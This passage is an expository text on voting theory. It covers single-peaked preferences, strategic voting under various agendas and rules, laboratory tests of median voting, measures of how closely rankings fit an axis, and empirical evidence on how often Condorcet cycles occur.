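The general limit of 4m − 6 questions is lower than the number unrestricted rankings can require only when there are at least 36 options. With ten options, the limit is 34, but a good sorting method never needs more than 22 questions. In Conitzer's simulations, the method with the 4m − 6 limit used about 3m questions on average.

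With a short list, the organiser may do better to sort the first few rankings and look for an axis that fits them. If V1 and V5 go first, their opposite rankings determine the axis, and each remaining voter needs to answer only four questions. But if the first voters have similar rankings, many axes may remain possible.

### Why answering in turn weakens the guarantee

Conitzer describes truthful answering as an ex post equilibrium when voters answer in turn. This means that each voter does best by answering truthfully, whatever the others' preferences are, provided the others are truthful too.

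This works because truthful voters answer according to their own preferences, whatever anyone said before them. Their answers therefore amount to a fixed set of ballots, and by the earlier dominance proof, answering truthfully is a best reply to any such set.

Truthful voting is not a dominant strategy when voters declare their peaks in turn, because later voters might react to what they hear. Suppose three voters do this and the committee adopts the median. The first voter ranks the options 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, from best to worst. The second, out of spite, plans to say 50 if the first says 10, and to say 10 otherwise. The third will say 50. If the first voter truthfully says 10, the declared peaks are 10, 50 and 50, so the first voter's last choice, 50, wins. If the first voter says 20 instead, the declared peaks are 20, 10 and 50, so their second choice, 20, wins.

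The organiser can make truthful voting a dominant strategy again by keeping all answers secret until the end, provided the axis is fixed in advance. Each voter's questions then depend only on that voter's own answers, so nobody can react to anyone else. No combination of answers to these questions can produce a ranking with a valley.

Secrecy is not enough if the axis is unknown. The first voter may give any ranking, including one with a valley on the axis the others share, so the lie from the previous section can again create a cycle, even if everyone else is truthful.

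### Voting in stages

Many committees never collect rankings but vote on pairs in stages, in an order called the agenda.

Suppose the true rankings are abc, bca and cba, and the agenda is a against b, then the winner against c. If everyone votes sincerely, b beats a 2–1 and then beats c 2–1, so b wins. The third voter, who prefers c, can do better by voting for a in the first round. Then a beats b 2–1, and c beats a 2–1 in the second round.

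| | Sincere voting | Third voter backs a first | First voter also looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | b beats a | a beats b | b beats a |
| Second round | b beats c | c beats a | b beats c |
| Winner | b | c | b |

The third voter's votes match the false ballot cab from the previous section, but here the voter does not need a fallback rule. After b loses to a, the agenda never compares b with c, so the cycle goes undetected and c wins.

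The first voter can prevent this by looking ahead. Both other voters prefer c to a, so a would lose the second round. The first round is therefore effectively a choice between b and c, and the first voter should vote for b, even though a is their favourite. With the second voter's vote, b then wins whatever the third voter does.

This defence requires the first voter to know the second voter's ranking. If that ranking were bac instead of bca, a would beat c in the second round, and the third voter's trick would elect a, their last choice. If the first voter had cautiously voted for b, they would have missed the chance to get a. The best vote in the first round for both the first and third voters therefore depends on which option the second voter ranks last.

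When voters know one another's preferences and look ahead, simple majority voting selects the Condorcet winner under any agenda. In *Content-Based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, Kleiner and Moldovanu (2017) identify agendas under which sincere voting is an equilibrium even when voters don't know one another's preferences.

They first show how the agenda above can fail. Each of three voters independently has one of the four single-peaked rankings and knows only how likely the others are to have each ranking. A voter gets 1 if their favourite wins, v if their second choice wins and 0 if their last choice wins. If bac and bca are equally likely and v is at most one half, there is an equilibrium in which voters with the ranking cba vote for a in the first round and everyone else votes sincerely. In this equilibrium, b loses in the first round whenever each option is one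 voter's favourite, even though b is the Condorcet winner.

### Starting with the extremes

With the same three options, only the order of the votes needs to change, so that a faces c first and the winner then faces b. With the rankings abc, bca and cba, c beats a 2–1 and b then beats c 2–1. If the third voter lies and backs a in the first round, a wins that round but loses to b in the next, so b still wins.

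Kleiner and Moldovanu trace the difference to gaps in the sets of options left after each vote. Under the first agenda, a victory for a leaves a and c, with a gap where b was. Under the second, the remaining options always form an unbroken stretch of the axis. They prove that if every vote has this property and uses simple majority, sincere voting is an ex post equilibrium at every stage and elects the Condorcet winner. If everyone else votes sincerely, no group can gain by coordinating its votes either.

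To see why, suppose the budget committee first votes between "30 or less" and "40 or more", and consider a voter whose peak is 20. Their vote matters only if the other four split 2–2. In that case, backing "30 or less" makes it win, and the voter can still secure 30, because the two voters who wanted at least 40 will help them reject anything lower. Both 40 and 50 are worse for this voter than 30, so backing "30 or less" is best.

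This leaves the organiser with several good agendas. For the five budgets, with sincere voting:

- **Halving.** "30 or less" beats "40 or more" 3–2, then 30 beats "20 or less" 3–2. This is Conitzer's search for the peak with the whole committee answering, and it takes two votes.
- **One option at a time from one end.** The committee rejects 10 by 4–1, rejects 20 by 3–2 and accepts 30 by 3–2.
- **Pairs of extremes.** 50 beats 10, 20 beats 50, 40 beats 20 and 30 beats 40, each by 3–2.

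The last agenda eliminates the budgets in the order 10, 50, 20 and 40, which is the collective ranking from the bottom up. But the theorem covers only the winner, so voters who care about the fallbacks might still have a reason to vote insincerely.

Some committees require more than a simple majority for certain options. Sincere voting then remains an equilibrium only if extreme options are at least as hard to adopt as moderate ones. Suppose three voters with the rankings abc, bac and cba decide first whether to accept a, and if not, choose between b and c. Adopting a takes two votes, but b needs all three. The bac voter should not reject a, because b would then fail and c would win. If a instead needs all three votes and b only two, rejecting a leads to b, so this voter can vote sincerely.

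With suitable thresholds, any of these agendas can reproduce every rule in Moulin's family of medians with n − 1 fixed ballots. The number of votes needed to adopt "k or less" must be n minus the number of fixed ballots at or below k. With fixed ballots at 10, 10, 10 and 50, for instance, two of the five voters can hold the budget to 20 or less. Voters may find this easier to understand because they never see a fixed ballot.

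Even with a good agenda, sincere voting is still not a dominant strategy. Suppose all votes use simple majority, and three voters decide whether to accept a and, if they reject it, choose between b and c. The first voter's ranking is bac. The second votes for a and then for c over b, and the third votes against a and then for c. If the first voter votes sincerely, the outcome is c, their last choice, but if they vote for a, the outcome is a. The second voter's behaviour fits no single-peaked ranking, so this example cannot arise if the others vote sincerely.

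### What parliaments do

In a survey by Rasch (2000) that Kleiner and Moldovanu reproduce, 16 of 25 parliaments vote on the most extreme proposals first. Under its rules, the Bundesrat, Germany's upper chamber, votes first on the proposal that departs furthest from the status quo. Members may still disagree about which proposal is the most extreme.

The US Congress instead puts the status quo last. When a bill has one amendment, the first vote chooses between the bill and the amended version, and the winner then faces the status quo. If the status quo lies at one end of the axis, the final vote can be between the options at the two ends, leaving a gap where the third option lies.

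Suppose the current budget is 10, the bill proposes 50 and an amendment would reduce that to 30. The voters are the budget committee, except that V3's ranking is now 30-20-10-40-50. If everyone votes sincerely, 30 beats 50 and then beats 10. But if V1, who likes 10 best and 50 least, votes for 50 in the first round, 50 beats 30 by 3–2 and then loses to 10 by 3–2.

Researchers have found individual cases of such manoeuvres, but Kleiner and Moldovanu cite several systematic studies in which strategic voting was rare. One explanation is that party discipline and the need to justify votes to constituents keep legislators from voting against their stated views. Kleiner and Moldovanu offer another explanation, which is that a strategic legislator votes the same way as a sincere one if the agenda starts with the extremes. The rarity of strategic voting therefore does not show that legislators would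 remain sincere under a worse agenda.

### Can voters see that truth is best?

Even when nobody can gain by lying, people may still lie if they don't understand this. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, apply a stricter standard that Shengwu Li proposed in 2015. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever the voter has to choose, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it.

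The idea came from auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. In a rising-price auction, so is staying in until the price reaches that value. The two auctions give the same result, but Bade and Gonczarowski cite evidence that people find it easier to see the right strategy in the rising-price auction.

Median voting fails this stricter test when there are at least three voters. If V3 truthfully reports a peak of 30, the worst case is that everyone else reports 10 and V3 gets their last choice. If V3 lies and reports 20, the best case is that everyone else reports 30 and V3 gets their favourite. This comparison changes the others' reports as well as V3's, so it doesn't show that lying pays. But a voter who cannot hold the other reports fixed in their mind may not see that reporting truthfully is best.

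Collecting the votes in stages does not solve the problem. The first voter to make a real choice under a median rule faces the same comparison, because the other voters can still bring about either extreme case.

The rule that adopts the smallest peak does pass if the organiser calls out the budgets from 10 upwards and stops as soon as anyone objects to going higher. At 10, V3 can let the process continue, knowing that the result will be no worse for them than 10. At 30, V3 objects and gets 30. Under the median rule, three voters would have to object, so V3 could object at 30 and still see the budget rise to 50.

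Bade and Gonczarowski prove that among rules that pick the smallest peak, the second-smallest and so on, only those that pick the smallest or the largest pass. They call the full family of efficient rules that pass "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". One voter chooses freely from a central range but needs others' consent to go beyond it, and more extreme options require more consent. For example, V3 might choose freely between 20 and 40 but need V1's and V2's agreement for 50. An organiser who wants the median because it treats voters equally therefore has to explain why truthful voting is best, since the rule doesn't make it obvious.

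### Truthful voting in the laboratory

In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) tested the median with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. Groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each member earned 100 points minus the distance between the result and their own assigned peak. Three rules were tested with 45 students each: the mean, the mean without the highest and lowest votes, and the median. The students played up to 80 rounds in changing groups. They knew everyone's peak and could watch the others' votes and revise their own until time ran out.

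| Rule | Average distance from the median peak | Average distance from the result of truthful voting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.95 | 8.45 |
| Mean without the two extreme votes | 13.26 | 9.41 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Under the first two rules, most votes were at 1 or 100. Discarding one vote at each end did not stop voters from exaggerating. Under the median, the voters in the middle reported numbers close to their peaks, and the others exaggerated much less than under the first two rules. The result was therefore nearly what truthful voting would have produced.

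Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found far less truthful voting in a harder task. In Karlsruhe, 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the participants used the mean, and half used a median rule that takes the median for each project and then scales the amounts to add up to 100. Under the median rule, 18.96% of the 1,440 votes matched the voter's true peak exactly, compared with 6.18% under the mean.

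These figures do not directly test the guarantee, because the scaling can reward lying. In one case the three medians were 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A voter who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get exactly that by reporting 35, 35 and 30. But none of the participants who could have done this found the right lie, so successful manipulation does not explain the low rate of truthful voting.

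A better explanation is that many lies made no difference. Puppe and Rollmann found that 59.72% of votes under the median rule were best replies if everyone else was truthful. Voters whose peaks could decide the result were truthful 29.86% of the time, compared with 16.23% for the rest. When participants could see everyone's peaks, these figures rose to 41.67% and 18.98%. Puppe and Rollmann add that voters also chose harmless lies over the truth in an earlier, one-dimensional experiment by Block (2014).

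However, some participants took risks by lying. When they could not see the others' peaks, they could not know whether a lie would be harmless, yet only 16.22% of votes were truthful. Some later said they had tried to irritate the others. Truthful voting also became less common in later rounds, so practice did not teach people to report their peaks.

Many of these lies do no damage if the organiser needs only the median, but they make the submitted peaks an unreliable record of what voters want. If V2 exaggerates from 20 to 10 and V4 from 40 to 50, a budget of 30 still wins when V3 votes. Without V3, the same two exaggerations widen the range of weak Condorcet winners from 20–40 to 10–50, and the tie rule may then choose a budget that most of the committee likes less than a more moderate one.

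## Judging an electorate that is only roughly single-peaked

In most real electorates, some voters, called outliers, will have sincere rankings that do not fit the axis. A single outlier can create a majority cycle. When V6, whose ranking is 50-10-40-20-30, replaced V5 on the budget committee, the majorities formed a cycle, but when V6 replaced V1 they did not. Whether outliers matter depends on how large the winner's lead is among the other voters.

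### When outliers cannot change the winner

Suppose k of the n voters are outliers, and option x beats option y by d votes among the rest. The outliers can reduce this lead by at most k, because each of them adds one vote to one side or the other, so x still beats y if d is greater than k. If x beats every rival by more than k votes among the other voters, it is therefore the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate.

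The condition means that the fitting voters who prefer x to y make up a majority of all the voters, outliers included. If v of the n − k fitting voters prefer x to y, their lead is v − (n − k − v) = 2v − n + k, which is greater than k exactly when v is greater than n/2.

Suppose the budget committee grows to eleven members, two of whom share V6's ranking.

| Ranking | Members | Fits the axis? |
|---|---|---|
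| 10-20-30-40-50 | 1 | Yes |
| 20-30-10-40-50 | 2 | Yes |
| 30-40-20-50-10 | 3 | Yes |
| 40-50-30-20-10 | 2 | Yes |
| 50-40-30-20-10 | 1 | Yes |
| 50-10-40-20-30 | 2 | No |

Among the nine members who fit the single-peaked pattern, 30 beats 20, 40 and 50 by 6–3 each and beats 10 by 8–1. Its smallest lead is three votes, so the two outliers cannot reverse any of these wins. Both rank 30 last, but it still beats 20, 40 and 50 by 6–5 each and 10 by 8–3. The other six pairwise elections also have leads of at least three votes among the nine, so the outliers cannot change the collective ranking, 30-40-20-50-10.

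If a third member with V6's ranking joined, 30 would tie with 20, 40 and 50. If a fourth joined too, there would be no Condorcet winner, because 40 would beat 30, 30 would beat 10 and 10 would beat 40.

The organiser can also check the safeguard using only the voters' peaks. Among the fitting voters, let c be the number whose peak is x, l the number whose peak is to its left and r the number whose peak is to its right. Option x gets at least c + r of these voters' votes against any option on its left, and at least c + l against any option on its right. It is therefore safe if c is greater than k plus the difference between l and r. When l and r are equal, the voters whose peak is x only have to outnumber the outliers. In the example, three members have their peak at 30, three to its left and three to its right, and there are two outliers, so 30 is safe.

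An option can win without passing this test. When V6 replaced V1, 40 was the Condorcet winner even though it only tied with 30 among the four voters who fit. The test is most useful before the vote, when a survey may suggest how many outliers to expect.

A large enough lead also protects against lying. By the folk theorem, a voter can't gain by replacing one Condorcet winner with another, so the remaining danger is a lie that creates a cycle. A voter who changes sides in a pairwise election changes the lead by two votes. So if x beats every rival by more than two votes in the full count, no single voter can stop x from winning, even with a ballot that has a valley. A lead of more than 2g votes is enough against a group of g voters.

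The committee of eleven has no such protection, because 30 wins three of its elections by one vote. If the member with the ranking 50-40-30-20-10 reports 40-50-20-30-10, then 20 beats 30, 30 beats 40 and 40 beats 20.

### Measuring how far the rankings are from fitting

The number of outliers is one measure of how close a set of rankings comes to being single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues survey several others, which suit different reasons for the misfit. If a few people misunderstood the question, it makes sense to count the voters one would have to remove. If many people reject a 20% tax rate on principle because it is the status quo, removing that option may reveal a shared axis. If voters depart only slightly from the axis, it is more informative to count the swaps of neighbouring options needed to make their rankings fit.

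The table gives these measures for V1 to V6 on the natural axis. The last column shows how hard each measure is to compute when the axis is unknown.

| Measure | V1 to V6 | Difficulty if the axis is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to remove | 1 (V6) | NP-complete |
| Options to remove for everyone | 2 (such as 10 and 30) | Time proportional to m³n |
| Options to remove, chosen separately for each voter | 2 for V6, none for the others | NP-complete |
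| Swaps of neighbouring options | 4, all in V6's ranking | NP-complete |

A fast method for the first measure never removes more than twice as many voters as necessary. The difficulty matters little when there are few options. With five options, a computer can try all 60 axes and count the ballots that fit each one.

Another measure applies when some options are variants of one another. Elkind and colleagues imagine a city that asks residents to rank plans for a library at one of several sites on Main Street, with several designs for each site. Residents may have single-peaked preferences over sites but not over designs. If every resident ranks each site's designs next to one another, we can treat each site as one option and test whether the rankings of sites are single-peaked. The measure is the size of the largest group of options we have to merge, and it takes time proportional to m³n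 to compute. With an odd number of residents, any cycle then involves only designs for a single site, so the majority's choice of site is still clear.

One could also divide the voters into groups and look for a separate axis for each group. This is fast for two groups and NP-complete for three or more. Even if every group fits its axis perfectly, the full electorate can still have a majority cycle. For example, the rankings abc and bca share an axis and cab fits one of its own, yet together the three produce the original cycle.

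### Why cycles become rarer as more voters fit

In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi proposed measuring how close an electorate is to single-peaked by the largest share of voters whose rankings fit one common axis. List, Luskin and colleagues adopt this measure in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) and call it S. They cite Niemi's work among the results suggesting that cycles become less likely as S rises. They also generated a million random sets of rankings of three options and found the same pattern in electorates of 101 voters.

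With strict rankings, S has a minimum that depends on the number of options, m. Each ranking fits 2^(m−1) of the m! possible axes, so the average axis fits a fraction 2^(m−1)/m! of the voters, and the best axis fits at least that many. This minimum is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five. An S of 70% is therefore impressive with five options but almost meaningless with three, where it is barely above the minimum.

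A simple model shows why a higher share helps. Suppose the axis is a, b, c and each voter independently fits it with probability s. Voters who fit are equally likely to have any of the four single-peaked rankings, and outliers are equally likely to have either of the two rankings that put b last. Three of the four single-peaked rankings place b above a, so a voter prefers b to a with probability 3s/4, and by symmetry prefers b to c with the same probability. If s is exactly two thirds, all six rankings are equally likely, and a very large electorate has a cycle about 8.8% of the time. If s is higher, b has an expected majority against each rival, and the chance of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. With 101 voters and s = 90%, the chance that b loses to a or c is below 1 in 1,000.

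But a high share does not rule out a cycle. Suppose 50 voters rank the options abc, 50 rank them bca and one ranks them cab. On the axis a, b, c, only the last voter is an outlier, so S is 99%. Yet a beats b 51–50, b beats c 100–1 and c beats a 51–50. The other 100 voters split evenly between a and b, so the outlier decides that contest.

### Options that do not lie on a line

Rankings sometimes fail to fit a line because the options are arranged in a different shape. Suppose a district must choose a clinic site from a junction x and three villages, a, b and c, each at the end of a separate road from x. People want the clinic near their home. The sites form a tree, which is a network of points and connections without loops, rather than a line. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if it has no valley along any path through the tree.

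In this example, a ranking fits if it puts the junction, x, first or second. Someone in village a ranks a first and x second, and may then order b and c either way. Of the 24 possible rankings, 12 fit, compared with 8 on a line. Elkind and colleagues suggest that political parties may also form a tree. Voters may agree on the order of the moderate parties but not on whether a party devoted to the environment is further left than one devoted to women's rights. Such parties can sit on separate branches.

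Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that a tree still guarantees a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd. Suppose we start at any option and keep moving to a neighbour that beats the current one, as long as there is one. We can never go straight back, because the option we just left lost to the current one, and we can't return by another route, because a tree has no loops. We must therefore stop at an option that beats all its neighbours.

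The option c where the walk stops also beats every option further away. Let d be a more distant option and y the neighbour of c on the path to d. A majority prefers c to y. If any of these voters preferred d to c, their ranking would have a valley at y, so they all prefer c to d. By a similar argument, a weak Condorcet winner always exists when the number of voters is even.

A tree does not guarantee a full collective ranking. If three voters all put the junction first and then rank the villages abc, bca and cab, the junction wins but the villages form a cycle. If the junction proves unsuitable, the committee has no fallback. Demange showed that a line is the only kind of tree that rules out such cycles.

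If all ballots must fit the tree and the number of voters is odd, the folk theorem still applies, so no voter can gain by lying about who should win. Vladimir Danilov extended Moulin's median rules to trees in 1994.

A circle, which is a natural shape for meeting times around the clock, offers much less. A ranking fits the circle if cutting it at some point gives a line on which the ranking is single-peaked, and the cut can differ between voters. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives an example with the options a, b, c and d in that order. The ranking badc does not fit the line, because c comes last although it lies between b and d. It fits the circle, because d is next to a there, so the voter's top two and top three options each form an unbroken arc. The ranking acbd fits neither the line nor the circle.

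With only three options, every ranking fits the circle, including the three that produce the original cycle. Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner proved that, with more options too, voters on a circle can produce any pattern of pairwise wins and losses. If voters may hold any ranking that fits the circle, dictatorships are the only rules without randomness that are strategy-proof and allow any option to win.

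Rankings can fit a circle even when the options lie along a road. If some residents want a new facility as close as possible and others want it as far away as possible, some rankings are single-peaked along the road and others are single-dipped. All of them are single-peaked on the circle formed by joining the two ends of the road, but there may be no line on which they are all single-peaked.

Cycles can also occur when positions vary along two dimensions. Suppose three parties and three voters each have a position on economic policy and one on social policy, and voters prefer parties closer to them. Party a is at (0, 0), b at (6, 0) and c at (3, 5).

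| Voter's position | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | abc |
| (5, 2) | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | bca |
| (2, 3) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 | cab |

Each voter's preferences are reasonable, but majority voting still produces the original cycle. When every combination of positions is an option, a Condorcet winner exists only if the voters' ideal points have a symmetry that is very unlikely in a large electorate. Without that symmetry, cycles can extend over the whole policy space.

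Single-peakedness can also be defined in two dimensions: a voter may not rank an option below two others if it lies between them on both axes. With four options, this may rule out nothing. If the two axes are a, b, c, d and b, d, a, c, no option lies between the same two others on both, so all 24 rankings fit. An organiser who adds a second dimension to explain a poor fit may therefore describe the voters better, but loses the guarantees about majorities.

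### How often real rankings fit an axis

Complete agreement on an axis is very rare. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, the main public library of ranking data, contains no single-peaked set of complete, strict rankings. There is less evidence on how many voters fit a common axis. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, knew of only one study that had measured how far real elections are from being single-peaked, and it found that most were far from it. Their own 7,582 "elections" come from sources such as sports results, music charts and statistics about cities, so they do not show how people vote.

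List and colleagues provide direct evidence on S from nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of people answer questions, spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues with three to five options each. Seven issues had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. Three had received a great deal of attention: the British monarchy, the Australian republic and an airport in New Haven.

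| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 75% |

The familiar issues had three options, so their 75% should be compared with a minimum of 67%. The little-known issues had four options and a minimum of 33%. On both sets of issues, participants began only about a quarter of the way from the minimum to a perfect fit.

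Discussion moved people closer to a shared axis on the less familiar issues, but agreement on the most preferred option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues explain the difference with an example about energy. Participants may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that gas is cleaner but more expensive, and that wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then place the three on one line from cheapest to cleanest while disagreeing about which is best.

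Another possible explanation is that participants merely copied rankings from politicians they trusted. To examine this, List and colleagues compared participants who knew more about the issue after the event with those who knew less. S rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points in the better-informed half and 5.2 in the other, which suggests that learning contributed to the increase. The size of the changes is uncertain, partly because the best-fitting axis could change over the weekend.

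These results give an organiser a reason to hold a discussion before a vote on an unfamiliar subject, but the margin safeguard is still not easy to satisfy. If 37% of voters remain outliers after the discussion, the test based on peaks requires more than 37% of the electorate to fit the axis and share a favourite.

Party preferences appear to follow ideology only roughly. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys in which people rated parties and candidates on an eleven-point scale. Among three parties in the Dutch election of 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings. Across all elections, people gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, and this distance alone explained about half the variation in ratings. But one dimension was rarely enough to describe the ratings; Barbaro and Kurella needed two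 in 34% of elections and three in 49%.

### How often cycles occur

Cycles are much rarer than one might expect from these figures. In *Consensus in organizations*, Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014) found "virtually no trace of a Condorcet paradox" in twelve presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, although the preferences did not satisfy any of the restrictions that rule out cycles. Each election had five candidates and about 13,000 to 20,000 voters. Seven voting rules also mostly ranked the same candidates best and worst. The ballots are public in PrefLib's *APA Election Data* (2017).

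Two recent studies cover far more contests. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined ranked ballots from political elections and internet polls, and Barbaro and Kurella's surveys cover national elections in 59 countries.

| Source | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
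| Surveys after national elections | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American elections include 28 held by the American Psychological Association, so they probably overlap with those Popov and colleagues studied.

Both American exceptions were cycles. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Eight voters could have ended the cycle by ranking Arab above Worlobah instead of below. In an Oakland school board election in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

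In such cases, the choice of fallback rule matters. Todd and Volić compared their own rule with three established ones across the sixteen American and Scottish elections that had no Condorcet winner. The established rules agreed except where ties complicated the comparison, but Todd and Volić's rule chose the same winner as the others in only six elections.

The internet polls look very different, but many were small, and a poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie. Those that did have a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. If each of 32 voters is equally likely to prefer either of two options, those options tie 14% of the time. The 26.4% figure therefore does not show how many polls had cycles. Still, a small committee with a long list of options resembles these polls more than it does a national election, and its organiser should have a tie rule and a fallback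 ready.

Barbaro and Kurella's surveys contain ratings from 424,413 people. The one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared after they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also examined every set of three parties or candidates in each election to look for cycles below the winner. Only five of the 8,099 sets formed a cycle.

To check that the samples had not missed cycles by chance, they drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents in each election. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of these samples produced a cyclical majority. They conclude that the paradox has virtually no empirical relevance, though they mention two earlier studies that probably found cycles, one in Denmark in 1994 and one in the United States in 2016. Their own data leave out several US presidential elections because the surveys asked about only two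 candidates.

Barbaro and Kurella also cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, most of which had no strict Condorcet winner among the parties. However, every election had at least one weak Condorcet winner, so the lack of a strict winner was never due to a cycle that left every party beaten.

### Why rare cycles do not show that voters are single-peaked

An electorate can be far from single-peaked and still have a clear collective ranking. Suppose 15% of voters hold each of the six rankings of a, b and c, and the remaining 10% also hold abc. The first 90% cancel out in every pairwise election, so the remaining 10% decide the results: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each by 55% to 45%. Yet the best axis fits only 70% of voters, barely more than the minimum of 67%. In the example with 101 voters, by contrast, 99% fitted an axis and there was still a cycle.

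In large surveys, nearly every possible ranking occurs, so conditions that exclude some rankings entirely, such as value restriction, almost never hold. Barbaro and Kurella attribute the absence of cycles to a looser pattern, in which voters put the middle party of three last less often than they do the other two. In the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 last among the three parties.

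That election also shows why a cycle can be unlikely even when results are close. Among 938 respondents, D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 votes, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by eight. To create a cycle, both results would have to reverse while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks. Only about 5% of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only ranking that contributes to both reversals. Sixteen extra voters with this ranking would be enough, but a new sample is very unlikely to add them without also adding voters whose rankings offset theirs.

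On this evidence, a large election will probably have a Condorcet winner, but an organiser does not get the guarantees that come with a shared axis. Brandt and colleagues cite similar evidence as a reason to study all combinations of rankings that have a Condorcet winner, not just single-peaked ones. As we have seen, the Condorcet rule is strategy-proof on that larger domain, but only if no voter can move the combination of rankings outside it by lying.

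### What strategic ballots can hide

The rankings voters report on their ballots may differ from their true rankings. A false report can hide a cycle, as it did when a voter with the ranking bca reported cba to stop a from winning. A researcher who sees only those ballots will find a Condorcet winner.

A false ballot can also create a cycle that the true rankings don't have, or make a single-peaked voter look like an outlier. V5's false ballot, 40-50-20-30-10, does both. So if voters had reason to vote strategically, neither the number of cycles nor the share of ballots that fit an axis is a reliable measure of their true rankings.

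Surveys avoid part of this problem, because rating a party does not help to elect it. Barbaro and Kurella treat the ratings as broadly sincere, as many studies of strategic voting do, but cannot rule out that the electoral system influences how people see the parties. The ratings also contain many ties and gaps, so the researchers treated equal ratings as indifference and ranked unrated parties last. When they instead broke the ties by adding small random amounts to the ratings, only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the trials.

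Most of the political ballots that Todd and Volić studied come from elections that eliminated candidates in rounds and transferred their votes. Voters had no pairwise count to influence, so these ballots can't show whether people would try to create cycles if the pairwise results decided the winner. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago lists this as an open question in research on Condorcet voting, along with whether voters would still line candidates up from left to right if the voting rule changed.
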